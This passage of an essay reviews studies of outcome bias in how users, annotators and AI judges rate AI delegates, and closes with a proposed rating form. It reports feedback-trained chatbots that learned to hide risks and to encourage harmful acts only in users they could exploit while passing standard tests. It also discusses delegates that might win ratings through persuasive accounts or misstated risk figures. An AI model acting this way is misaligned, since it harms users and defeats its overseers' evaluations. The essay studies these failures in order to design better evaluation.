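In another of Williams and colleagues' tasks, users did rate the chatbot after acting on its advice. A simulated user, played by GPT-4o-mini, was unsure whether to try something harmful, such as gambling, smoking or skipping medication. The chatbot gave advice, and a separate prediction determined how likely the user was to go ahead. The user then told the chatbot what they had decided and how it felt, and the chatbot replied.

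Users who went ahead reported a good experience, which could raise their ratings for the rest of the conversation. Training averaged the ratings of both replies, so a happy user's rating of the second reply also counted in favour of the earlier advice. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, and many more users went ahead.

Of these feedback-trained models, this one comes closest to the predicted delegate. It learned to recommend something that felt good when users rated it but would probably cause harm later. But the users' experience didn't depend on luck, because going ahead always felt good. The result therefore shows what happens when users give ratings before the losses occur, rather than when they judge a gamble by how it turned out.

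Williams and colleagues' method of selecting conversations could also favour gambles if luck did vary. Suppose the phone-contract delegate uses threats half the time, and users rate each deal in proportion to its savings. The best-rated sixteenth would consist entirely of successful threats. Failed threats would make up only 40% of the worst-rated sixteenth, and accepted discounts the other 60%. A delegate trained on these examples would probably learn to threaten more often, even though threats save less on average.

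A model could exploit users who rate this way even if they were a minority. In a task that resembled therapy, Williams and colleagues made only 2% of users reward the chatbot for encouraging harmful behaviour. It learned to recognise these users from notes about their character and to encourage only them. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between the trained model and the original. In a version with equal numbers of both kinds of user, the chatbot learned to identify them by their favourite colour. A delegate might similarly learn which users judge by results and take unwise risks only for them, though nobody seems to have tested this.

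### Learning from chance results without a rater

Developers can also leave out the rater and score a model directly on what happens. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) did this with a 14-billion-parameter model that forecast events on Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events. The model read recent headlines and gave a probability *p* that an event would happen. Its penalty, the Brier score, was (p − 1)² if the event happened and p² if it didn't.

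Luck strongly affects each penalty but doesn't change which forecast is best. If the true probability is *q*, the average penalty is:

(p − q)² + q × (1 − q)

The second part comes from chance and is the same for every forecast. The first part is zero only when *p* equals *q*, so an honest forecast has the lowest average penalty.

Suppose an event has an 80% chance. A forecast of 80% has an average Brier penalty of 0.16, while a forecast of 100% has an average penalty of 0.20. But the 100% forecast scores better whenever the event happens, which is four times out of five. Someone who only picked the better-scoring forecast each time would usually choose the overconfident one, just as someone comparing phone contracts would usually choose the threat. The Brier score avoids this mistake because it penalizes the occasional error heavily enough to give the overconfident forecast a worse average.

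Turtel and colleagues trained on 10,000 real questions, then added 100,000 automatically generated ones. On 1,265 later questions, the results were as follows, with lower numbers better in both columns:

| Forecaster | Average Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| Trained model, combining seven forecasts | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
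| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Calibration error measures the gap between stated probabilities and how often events happen. Combining seven forecasts may account for some of the improvement, but a model trained with the same method on only the 10,000 real questions had a Brier score of 0.199, which was also better than the original's.

Training on chance results still went wrong when the method distorted the rewards. With ordinary GRPO, which divides rewards by their standard deviation, 39.3% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% without the division. Many of the ordinary GRPO forecasts were exactly 0% or 100%. Some of the extreme forecasts came with reasoning that acknowledged uncertainty, though extreme forecasts can be correct. This fits what Bereket and Leskovec found about the same division.

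Turtel and colleagues also showed the model each question only once. They warn that a model that sees questions again after learning the answers memorises what happened instead of learning to forecast. A delegate trained repeatedly on the same few hundred deals might similarly memorise which ones had been lucky.

Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Your Own Research* that training on chance results can also improve how a model gathers evidence. They trained a model with web search on more than 2,100 resolved Polymarket questions, again using the Brier score. Its calibration improved by 30–40%, and its average number of attempted searches fell from 3.8 to 2.25.

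Forecasting is easier to learn from results than bargaining is. An event turns out the same way whatever the model predicts, so one result shows how every forecast would have scored. When a delegate sets a deadline, the result doesn't show what haggling would have earned, so the delegate has to try both approaches many times.

### Negotiators trained on their deals

Several experiments in 2026 trained negotiators on the deals they made, without asking users for their opinion. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained a buyer based on a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters. At first, the buyer's opening offers were close to the most it could pay. Early in training it learned to open much lower, and the share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell to its lowest point. Later it lowered its opening offers again but negotiated for longer,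 and about 90% of negotiations ended in a deal.

The buyer took a greater risk of losing the deal at first. That risk can be worthwhile if better prices make up for the lost deals, so the fall in completed deals isn't evidence that lucky bargains had misled the buyer.

The seller in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) earned a reward of:

(sale price − cost) / (list price − cost)

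The seller's reward could not exceed 1 and was 0 if there was no deal. Suppose an item costs $100 and lists at $200. A certain sale at $150 earns 0.5, while a 70% chance of selling at $180 earns 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 on average. Training should favour holding out, which is right for a seller who cares only about average profit. If the uncertain sale were at $170 instead, it would earn 0.49 on average, and training should favour the certain sale. A run of lucky sales could still mislead the model for a while, but the reward doesn't favour gambles just because they usually win.

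Giving a delegate a reward of zero when it fails to sell assumes that the failure costs nothing. A homeowner who loses a buyer may have to pay another month's mortgage, and the reward would not account for that loss.

In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026), small models trained on the value of their deals also became firmer. Before training, they often gave up a lot as soon as the other side resisted. Afterwards they conceded more selectively, protecting the items worth most to them and trading away less valuable ones. In Project Deal, users hardly seemed to notice the difference between strong and weak bargaining, so training on user satisfaction might not have taught the models to bargain this way.

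### Lessons from bad luck

Some AI agents learn from their own results by writing down a lesson after each task and reading it before the next one, which changes their behaviour without further training. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026), the closest test of outcome bias itself, examined whether bad luck leads these agents to write lessons that make their later decisions worse.

Nakayashiki used 256 invented tasks, each with two tools. A log of at least 180 past runs per tool showed that one had succeeded 80–93% of the time and the other 50–70%. In a scripted run, an agent chose the better tool, which either worked or failed by chance. One more failure could not make that tool's record worse than the other's. A model wrote a lesson from the run. A fresh session of the same model read the lesson, the full log and the latest result, and chose a tool for the next run.

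After a chance failure, models chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time if they read a lesson written from that failure, and 0.4% of the time if they read an irrelevant note instead. The failure and the log were the same in both cases. The lesson added no evidence, so writing it had made the model give the failure too much weight. Lucky successes with the worse tool had almost no such effect.

Some of the models' caution after a failure may have been reasonable. In half of the tasks, the models read in the log that failures were independent one-off events, and the effect was only 4.2 percentage points. In the other half, a recent failure might have meant that the tool was still broken, and the effect was 18.1 points, so the smaller figure is the better measure of outcome bias. Bad luck clearly affected the next choice of six of the 11 models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and Kimi K3, but had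 little or no effect on the three Claude and two GPT models.

These agents did not negotiate, no user rated them, and their underlying models were not retrained. But unlike the studies of feedback training, the experiment holds the decision fixed and changes only the luck. A delegate that kept such lessons might accept the next offer too quickly after one buyer walked away, even if its users judged it fairly.

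Nakayashiki also added three sentences telling the model to judge whether the decision was sound given what the agent knew beforehand. This lowered the rate of bad choices after a chance failure from 11.6% to 7.5%. Using the same instruction after successes and failures, and allowing the model to say that nothing needed to change, lowered it to 3.1%.

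## What makes raters judge the decision instead of the result?

Several obvious remedies have failed. Principals' ratings still depended on luck when they answered separate questions about the decision and the outcome, when they had stated their wishes beforehand, and when they could have chosen not to look at the result. Outsiders with no stake rated in much the same way. In Loewenfeld's follow-up, letting principals see the incentives they had created and revise their bonuses didn't eliminate the problem either. The more promising measures control what raters know or think about when they judge.

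### Asking before the result arrives

Luck can't affect a rating made before the result is known. In Toulouse, principals who decided on the bonus before learning the result rewarded the dominant option far more often than the worse one. Early ratings are also less noisy. In the phone contract, threatening to cancel saves $18.50 less than the discount on average, but the savings from a single threat vary with luck, with a standard deviation of about $124. If users rate in proportion to savings, a developer needs about 180 rated threats before the gap is twice its standard error. Ratings made before the threat don't have that noise, though users will still disagree with each other.

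Many deals reveal their result at once, before the user has rated the decision. A phone company, for example, answers a threat within seconds. The developer could hide the answer until the user has rated the threat, but most of Brownback and Kuhn's principals looked at the die when they could, and customers would probably resent having to wait. The delegate could instead ask the user to rate the threat before making it, but that would interrupt a user who wanted a delegate precisely to avoid such questions. It would also give the delegate a chance to mislead the user, as sometimes happened in Pan and colleagues' bargaining games.

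The timing of a rating can also affect what a human agent does. In *The Foresighted Outcome Effect*, a dissertation at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, Lerer (2020) used an investment game in which agents chose between a sure option and a risky one, and principals could punish them. Agents took less risk when they expected the principal to know the result before judging them. Coaches at a youth basketball club in Jerusalem also became more cautious in scenarios from their own work.

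A questionnaire suggested that the chance of losing matters more to people who expect a judge to know the result, which may be why these agents played safe. Lerer also considered whether they did so to keep the principal from learning what the other option would have brought, but the effect persisted when the principal was going to learn that anyway.

The effect didn't appear in a version where principals could reward agents but not punish them. This might help explain why agents in Toulouse, who could only gain a bonus, reacted so little to their principals' bias. But this compares separate experiments, and the agents in Toulouse weren't choosing between a safe option and a risky one.

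For a human agent, then, an early rating helps most if the agent knows about it in advance. An estate agent who expects the seller to rate them after the sale may turn down a risk worth taking, even if the seller would have judged it fairly. An AI delegate may not worry in the same way, because its caution depends on how its developers trained it.

### Judging agents side by side

In *When Performance Trumps Gender Bias*, Bohnet, van Geen and Bazerman (2016) found that evaluators focused more on individual performance when they assessed candidates together, and more on group stereotypes when they assessed them one at a time. It therefore seemed reasonable to hope that comparison would reduce outcome bias too.

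In *Overcoming the outcome bias* (Sezer, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), participants gave more weight to outcomes when they judged two people together than when they judged one alone, contrary to the researchers' predictions. One person had fair intentions but their actions turned out badly, while the other had selfish intentions and their actions turned out well. Participants who saw only one of them paid more attention to intentions when they rewarded and punished people, and when they considered dealing with them again. The same thing happened when outsiders recommended how to divide money between investment managers.

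These findings can be reconciled, because comparing two people draws attention to whatever visibly differs between them. In hiring, that may be their record of performance, which the employer should be looking at. When raters compare two finished deals, the visible difference is likely to be the price.

Sezer and colleagues found that drawing attention to intentions before participants learned the outcomes helped those who judged two people together overcome outcome bias. This suggests that a rater should review the decision first and see the result later, if at all.

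Journals have retracted several other papers by co-author Francesca Gino over concerns about their data. Gino's collaborators state on Many Co-Authors' page *Overcoming The Outcome Bias* that she collected none of the data for these five experiments. Zhang writes that only she and Sezer had access to the surveys and data files.

The experiments contrasted fair people with selfish ones, but an agent with good intentions can still make a bad decision. Even so, the findings are a warning for feedback training, where annotators often compare two responses. If both transcripts end with a price, the annotator will find it much easier to compare the prices than the judgement behind them. Rating one deal at a time removes the temptation to compare prices and lets the annotator record how much better one choice was than another.

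### Holding agents to account for how they worked

An organisation can also have its agents expect to justify how they went about a task (*process accountability*) rather than answer only for the results (*outcome accountability*). A home seller who wants to be fair might do this by asking the agent to defend each step of the negotiation.

An agent who has to defend every step has a reason to choose the tactic that is easiest to defend, even when an unusual buyer calls for a different one, and that can cost the seller money. In *Accountability Systems and Group Norms*, Patil, Tetlock and Mellers (2017) examined how process and outcome accountability affect two opposite errors, sticking too closely to the rules and straying too far from them.

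Managers who must justify their answers may also favour whatever style of decision making their colleagues like, which *Do the Right Thing* calls "policy bolstering". In an advertising agency, for example, the research department might insist on figures and the creative department on intuition. An estate agent who must justify decisions might bargain in the way other estate agents respect, which may not be the best way to sell the client's house.

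The best evidence that judging people on their methods can worsen their performance comes from forecasting. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters in a ten-month tournament to answer for their accuracy, their methods or both. Those who answered for accuracy did significantly better than those who answered for methods, by about as much as forecasters gained from working in a team. Those who answered for both did not do clearly worse than those who answered for accuracy alone.

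Outcome accountability works unusually well in a forecasting tournament, because people are scored on many questions and much of the luck averages out. Unlike a seller with one house, a company that runs thousands of negotiations can also average out luck this way, so it would lose useful information if it ignored results altogether.

This research measured how well people performed when they were held accountable. It didn't measure how fairly they were rated, so it doesn't show that a principal who asks about process will disregard the result. A seller can ask an agent to explain a refusal and still find the explanation weak because the seller knows the buyer left.

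### Teaching raters a standard

Raters might do better with a clear definition of a good decision. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using Knox and colleagues' van game. They wanted participants to judge paths by regret, that study's measure of decision quality, so they tried showing them each path's regret, teaching them to work it out, and rewording the question.

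| What changed | People in each group | Shift towards judging by regret |
|---|---|---|
| Screen displays each path's regret | 43 and 42 | Significant |
| Lesson on regret, then ratings in the same game | 10 and 10 | Significant |
| Lesson on regret, then ratings in a new game | 10 and 10 | None |
| Question asks which path "reflects better decision-making" | 9 and 9 | Small, not significant |
| Same question, in a game with luck | 10 and 10 | Small, not significant |

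The lesson included worked examples and practice with feedback. It changed how people judged the van but not how they judged a spaceship in a second game with different rewards. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that participants were tired. These participants reported more trouble concentrating than those taught the easier standard of adding up rewards, who did apply their lesson to the new game. Untrained participants also already judged largely by regret, so the lesson had less to change.

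The game in the successful lesson involved no luck, so the result doesn't show that training makes people ignore luck. The version in the last row of the table comes closer to outcome bias, because a van that enters a tunnel comes out of another tunnel at random. Taking a tunnel is wise when the van is far from its destination and unwise when it is near, but an unwise choice can still end well. Judging the choice by regret means ignoring where the van comes out.

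Asking about "better decision-making" made no reliable difference there, and on a second measure the answers moved slightly in the wrong direction. With ten people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a useful effect. Another wording, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", brought answers significantly closer to regret, although the researchers had meant it to make people consider where the van ended up. It may have worked by putting raters back at the moment of choosing, or the result may be a chance finding among several tests.

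A company could reasonably train paid annotators on phone contracts if they will rate them all day, but it couldn't expect ordinary users to take a lesson. Rewording the question seems too weak to rely on. Displaying the answer worked best, but the researchers could show each path's regret only because they had written the rules of the game, whereas for a real negotiation someone has to estimate the odds.

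### Would an AI judge be fairer?

An AI model, rather than the user, could rate the delegate's decisions. The main advantage is that a developer can delete the result from the transcript before the model reads it, whereas a user who has just lost a phone contract can't be made to forget it. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, cites research that distinguishes, for AI models too, between telling them to ignore information and keeping it from them.

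If the model does see the result, whether it can still judge the decision on its own depends largely on which model it is. Jhang tested for hindsight bias by having models estimate how likely a particular consequence was in 90 short everyday situations. They did this either without knowing what had happened or after learning that the consequence had occurred. In the second case, they had to ignore the outcome and judge from the situation alone.

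When told to set the outcome aside, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash all gave slightly lower probabilities after learning that the consequence had occurred, the opposite of hindsight bias. When Jhang removed that instruction, estimates rose by 3.93 percentage points for Sonnet 5.5 and by 0.85 for Gemini 3.8 Flash at its higher effort setting. These shifts are small, but the situations came from a public dataset that the models may have seen in training. The test also asked for probabilities, and a judge can estimate those correctly and still think worse of a decision that failed.

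Earlier models did much worse on a similar task. In a 2024 replication of a study on legal responsibility, cited by Nakayashiki, hindsight affected language models far more than it affected people. In Nakayashiki's own experiment with current models, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote that one chance failure "does not show the selection was wrong". Other models drew the wrong lesson, and telling them to judge the decision by what the agent had known helped some more than others. With this instruction, Gemini 3.8 Flash went from choosing the worse tool 12.5% of the time after a chance failure to never choosing it, while Mistral Large 4 went from 16.9% to 18.4%. These models were writing advice for themselves, not rating someone else, so a developer would need to test the model that will do the rating.

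A judge that isn't swayed by luck may still be swayed by other irrelevant information. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), two AI judges checked a database transfer and confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived. One had also read a false warning from a supposed expert and gave a score of 0.70, while the other gave 0.99. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) found that earlier scores influenced the scores AI judges gave. In the one case where the study tried remedies, neither step-by-step reasoning nor an explicit warning reduced the effect. So if a developer deletes the price but leaves in the user's one-star rating, luck can still affect the judge's score through that rating.

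The judge should preferably be a different model from the delegate, because AI evaluators may favour options they chose themselves. Zhuang, Cao and colleagues studied this tendency in *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*.

AI judges ignore some things that sway people. In *Judge AI* (2025), the older model GPT-4o decided a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. A sympathetic portrait of the defendant didn't affect its decision, although it had influenced 31 American federal judges in an earlier experiment. But AI judges can still disagree with experts. *Could ChatGPT and co. replace forensic experts?* asked three AI models whether doctors had been at fault in nine fictional cases. The models reached the same kind of conclusion as a panel of experts in 86 of 135 answers. In one case about COVID-19, the panel found a treatment mistake, but all 15 AI answers found no fault.

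We found no test in which an AI judge rated a negotiator's decision when only luck changed the outcome. A developer could easily run one by giving the judge the same transcript with a good ending and a bad one, in separate sessions, and comparing the scores.

### Can a delegate talk its way to a good rating?

A rater who doesn't know the result has to rely on an account of the decision, which the delegate may have written. Training on such ratings could teach the delegate to explain itself persuasively instead of bargaining well. Results are harder to fake, at least when the user can check them, for example on a phone bill. They can also reveal what the explanation conceals about the delegate's effort, such as whether it looked up competing offers before making a threat.

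AI judges can be swayed by how a recommendation is presented. In *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* (2026), an AI judge compared systems that recommended a series of interventions. It ranked the system whose decisions led to the worst outcomes highest, because that system recommended too much and did so fluently and confidently. The study attributes this to known biases towards long and confident answers, and hasn't yet tested whether other judges would make the same mistake.

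Persuasion can also backfire. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) found that AI models judging personal conflicts became sceptical when narrators justified themselves, and blamed them more when they criticised themselves. A delegate trained on such a model's ratings might therefore learn to stop admitting mistakes.

It is better to use results to check what the delegate said and did, but not to rate its decision. Suppose the delegate tells users that only 1% of threats go wrong, but the true figure is 5%. One deal will rarely expose this. Over 200 deals, however, about ten threats would go wrong, and if the delegate's figure were right, there would hardly ever be that many failures by chance. The developer can then correct the figure that raters see, so the delegate gains nothing by stating its own figure more confidently.

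Hidden effort is also less of a problem with AI delegates. A developer can record a delegate's searches and messages, and a rater who knows how the delegate prepared has less to learn from the price. This assumes the record is complete and the rater reads it.

The reply works less well for rare deals. Tomasik (2013) argues in *Should We Base Moral Judgments on Intentions or Outcomes?* that judging by outcomes is sometimes the best way to improve performance, but that expected value is the better standard when the judge has strong prior knowledge or repeated trial and error isn't practical. With phone contracts, people have plenty of prior knowledge and many chances to learn by trial and error. A family selling an unusual house can't run repeated trials and may also lack reliable odds, so a persuasive agent could mislead them under either standard.

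### A feedback form for the phone contract

The best-supported measures are to collect ratings early, have raters judge one deal at a time, and show them the facts of the decision first. A developer might combine these as follows in a rating form for the delegate that renegotiates phone contracts. The form is a proposal based on the evidence above, and nobody seems to have tested it.

The form should give users the information they need before it asks for any judgement. *Beyond Individual Fault*, a framework for assessing medical liability in obstetrics, similarly requires assessors to establish what information was available, how uncertain it was and what the reasonable alternatives were before they consider whether the doctor fell short. For the phone contract, the screen would show that the discount saves $60 for certain, and that in past cases a threat saved $70 about 95 times in 100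 and lost $500 the other five. These figures should come from the developer's records, not from the delegate.

| When | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before the delegate makes a threat | What guaranteed saving would be just as good for you as making this threat? | An amount in dollars, which can be negative |
| When the provider has replied | Does the delegate's report match what the provider sent you? | Yes, no or not sure |
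| A year later | Did you lose anything that the delegate hadn't warned you about? | Yes or no, with details |

Only the first answer rates the decision. A user who values every dollar equally would answer $41.50, which is $18.50 less than the discount. One who couldn't afford to lose $500 might answer $10. Both users would give a thumbs-down, and in a comparison both would prefer the discount. Dollar amounts show how far apart their answers are, and can go low enough to rate a rare disaster. The answer box should start empty, because a suggested figure could influence the answer. Many people will find the question hard, so the developer should first check that users give a threat a lower value when its odds get worse.

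The early answer has to be the rating. If the form used it only to remind users what they had wanted, then asked for a rating after the deal, luck would probably affect the ratings again, as it did in the Heidelberg experiment.

The other two questions are about facts, so an honest delegate isn't punished for bad luck. A user who loses the contract after a clear warning can be angry and still answer "no" to the last question, while a user whose delegate had called the threat completely safe would answer "yes". The form should display the original warning next to this question so the user needn't rely on memory. The form will still miss most false assurances, because most threats work.

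Asking the user before every threat would defeat the purpose of a delegate, so the developer could ask in a small random sample of deals. Trained annotators or an AI judge could rate decisions in other deals from the same screen, one at a time and without seeing the result or the user's reaction. If a user already knows how a deal ended, the form should skip the first question and leave rating the decision to one of these raters.
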